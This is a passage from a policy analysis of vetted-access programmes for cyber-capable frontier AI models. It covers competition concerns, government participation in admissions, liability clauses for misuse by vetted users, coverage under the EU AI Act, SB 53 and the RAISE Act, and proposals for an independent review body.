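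Strict controls may also defeat their own purpose. RANE, a risk-analysis firm, warns that limits on American models could help Chinese companies sell competing ones abroad. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy treats the June restrictions as a question of AI sovereignty, a country's ability to use AI without another government's permission. A country that wants this independence may well choose a model it can download, which no developer or government can take away, but then nobody vets the model's users.

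### Large firms and competitors

OpenAI argued in April that nobody should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. The usual reply is that someone must choose while a model is too dangerous for general release, and that a developer understands its own model best. The objection has been weaker since October because anyone who does security work can now apply to Anthropic for Defense Access, but it still applies to the higher tiers and to each new model in its first weeks.

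A related complaint is that early access favours companies that are already powerful. Glasswing's launch partners included Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Smaller security firms outside the project had to compete for about six months without the model their larger rivals were using. Participants also received usage credits for the model.

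There was a good security reason to give the model to large companies first. A flaw in Windows or Amazon's cloud can affect millions of people who never chose a supplier for its security, and starting with a thousand small firms would have protected fewer people. But this reason is stronger for companies that repair their own code than for those that sell security services. CrowdStrike's software also runs on many computers and needs protection, but a smaller rival may question why that should give CrowdStrike an advantage in selling other services.

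Falling prices have reduced the inequality a little. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and now charges from $8 and $40 for Mythos 5.2, about two-thirds less. Small firms still face the cost of preparing documents, managing devices and running background checks.

The developers' own products create a conflict of interest. Anthropic sells a code scanner, Claude Security, and OpenAI has one under the Daybreak name. Another company that wants to build a scanner on Mythos must describe its product to Anthropic and wait for approval, so Anthropic decides whether a possible competitor may use its best model. There is no public evidence that either developer has abused this position. Keeping sales staff out of admission decisions would reduce the risk. Publishing approval times for competitors and other applicants would let outsiders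 check whether competitors wait longer.

### What the government might learn about defenders

The objection that developers monitor defenders' conversations is stronger when a government takes part in admissions. An applicant for Specialized Access must show that it is authorized to test a critical system and explain what it can't do with the tier below. An electricity company outside the United States would therefore tell US officials which systems it tests and where it needs help.

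Under the published rules, the government takes part in reviewing applications. The rules do not mention sharing members' conversations with it, and there is no public evidence that the NSA reads them. Developers can receive legal demands for data they hold, so storage under the customer's control helps protect members from those demands as well as from careless employees. Anthropic could reassure applicants by naming the agency that takes part and stating how long it keeps their documents.

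### Who pays when a vetted user does harm

Suppose an employee of a small testing firm uses Daybreak Red to break into a hospital that never hired the firm, and the attack costs the hospital $20 million. The employee has committed a crime. The June order tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but a prosecution may recover little of the money.

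The hospital could sue the testing firm. It might also sue OpenAI, arguing that the company vetted the firm carelessly or ignored warning signs. OpenAI's trusted-access terms require the customer to cover OpenAI's costs, and any damages OpenAI owes to others, when someone uses the customer's approved credentials in violation of those terms. The usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. Government bodies are exempt if the law forbids them to make such a promise.

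This clause protects OpenAI only as far as the customer can pay. If a customer has $1 million, OpenAI could recover at most 5% of a $20 million judgment from it. A large bank could pay in full, so the clause matters most to the customers least likely to go bankrupt.

The wording may also make honest customers liable, because it covers "any use" of the credentials that violates the terms, which could include use by a thief. A company whose account was stolen might owe OpenAI for an attack it did not commit, although a court might read the clause more narrowly. The clause does not seem to cover a member who followed every rule but damaged a client's system by accident.

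Vetting could increase or reduce the developer's own liability. Careful checks help show that the developer acted reasonably, but they also give it more knowledge of its users, and more ability to stop misuse, than it has with the public. The 2025 proposal for differential access suggested that governments protect developers who follow agreed safeguards. Without such protection, developers might refuse deserving applicants to avoid lawsuits. But they would have less reason to check anyone carefully if the protection were unconditional, so it would make sense to protect only developers that let an outsider audit their vetting.

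### What the new AI laws cover

The EU AI Act probably covers restricted models supplied to customers in the EU, because it applies to models that companies supply commercially, even for free, and makes no general exception for those with few users. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A serious incident can include harm that an AI system causes indirectly, so an attack by a vetted user that disrupted a European power grid might qualify. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules.

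California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model they deploy. Letting outside organisations use a model counts as deployment unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so a limited release like Glasswing probably needs a report. The report must state the general restrictions on the model's use.

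SB 53 covers misuse by members much less well. Developers must report certain critical incidents, but the law's cyberattack provisions cover only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The harm must also be very large, such as more than $1 billion in damage from one incident. The hospital attack would fall outside these provisions because an employee directed it and it did too little damage.

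New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California. None of the three laws entitles a refused applicant to join a programme or to have an outsider review the refusal. They regulate the safety of the model much more than how fairly developers choose its users.

### What an independent body would need

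At the Glasswing launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body, bringing together companies and governments, might be the "ideal home for continued work on these large-scale cybersecurity projects". Under this proposal, the body would run the projects, but Anthropic did not offer to let it overrule the company's admission decisions. Separate bodies should probably run the scanning and judge complaints about it, because an organisation that did both would be reviewing its own work.

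To hold developers to account, a review body would need most of the following powers.

| Power | What it would achieve | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Read applications and the developer's reasons | Find honest applicants whom the developer wrongly refused | Leaks would help impostors |
| Order a new review or restore access | Give applicants a remedy | The developer might still face blame if the person did harm |
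| Send false applications without warning the reviewers | Measure how many impostors get in | The testers need legal protection |
| Publish refusals, removals and confirmed misuse for each tier | Let the public compare developers | Small tiers could reveal a customer's identity |
| Pass on warnings about removed members | Stop a criminal from moving to another developer | One mistaken warning could exclude an honest firm everywhere |

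Nobody outside the companies can now say whether the share of a developer's refusals that are wrong is nearer to 1% or 50%, but even a small audit would narrow that range. If the body examined a random sample of 200 refusals and judged 20 of them wrong, the true share would probably lie between about 6% and 15%. The body would also have to sample admissions, because a developer could reduce wrongful refusals by admitting everyone.

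Developers could give a body these powers by contract, without waiting for legislation, but a developer could then end the contract after an embarrassing finding. A body that depended on Anthropic's yearly donations might also hesitate to criticise Anthropic. A fixed, long-term levy on all participating developers would give it more security. A law would be stronger still, but it would normally bind companies in only one country or bloc.

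No private body could have reversed the Commerce Department's June order. Conner wants Congress to let the executive restrict a dangerous model temporarily, provided it discloses the action and the courts can review it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar proposal days before the order. He wanted the government to be able to block a model after an outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Neither proposal would by itself help someone a developer had wrongly refused, because that dispute is with a private company.
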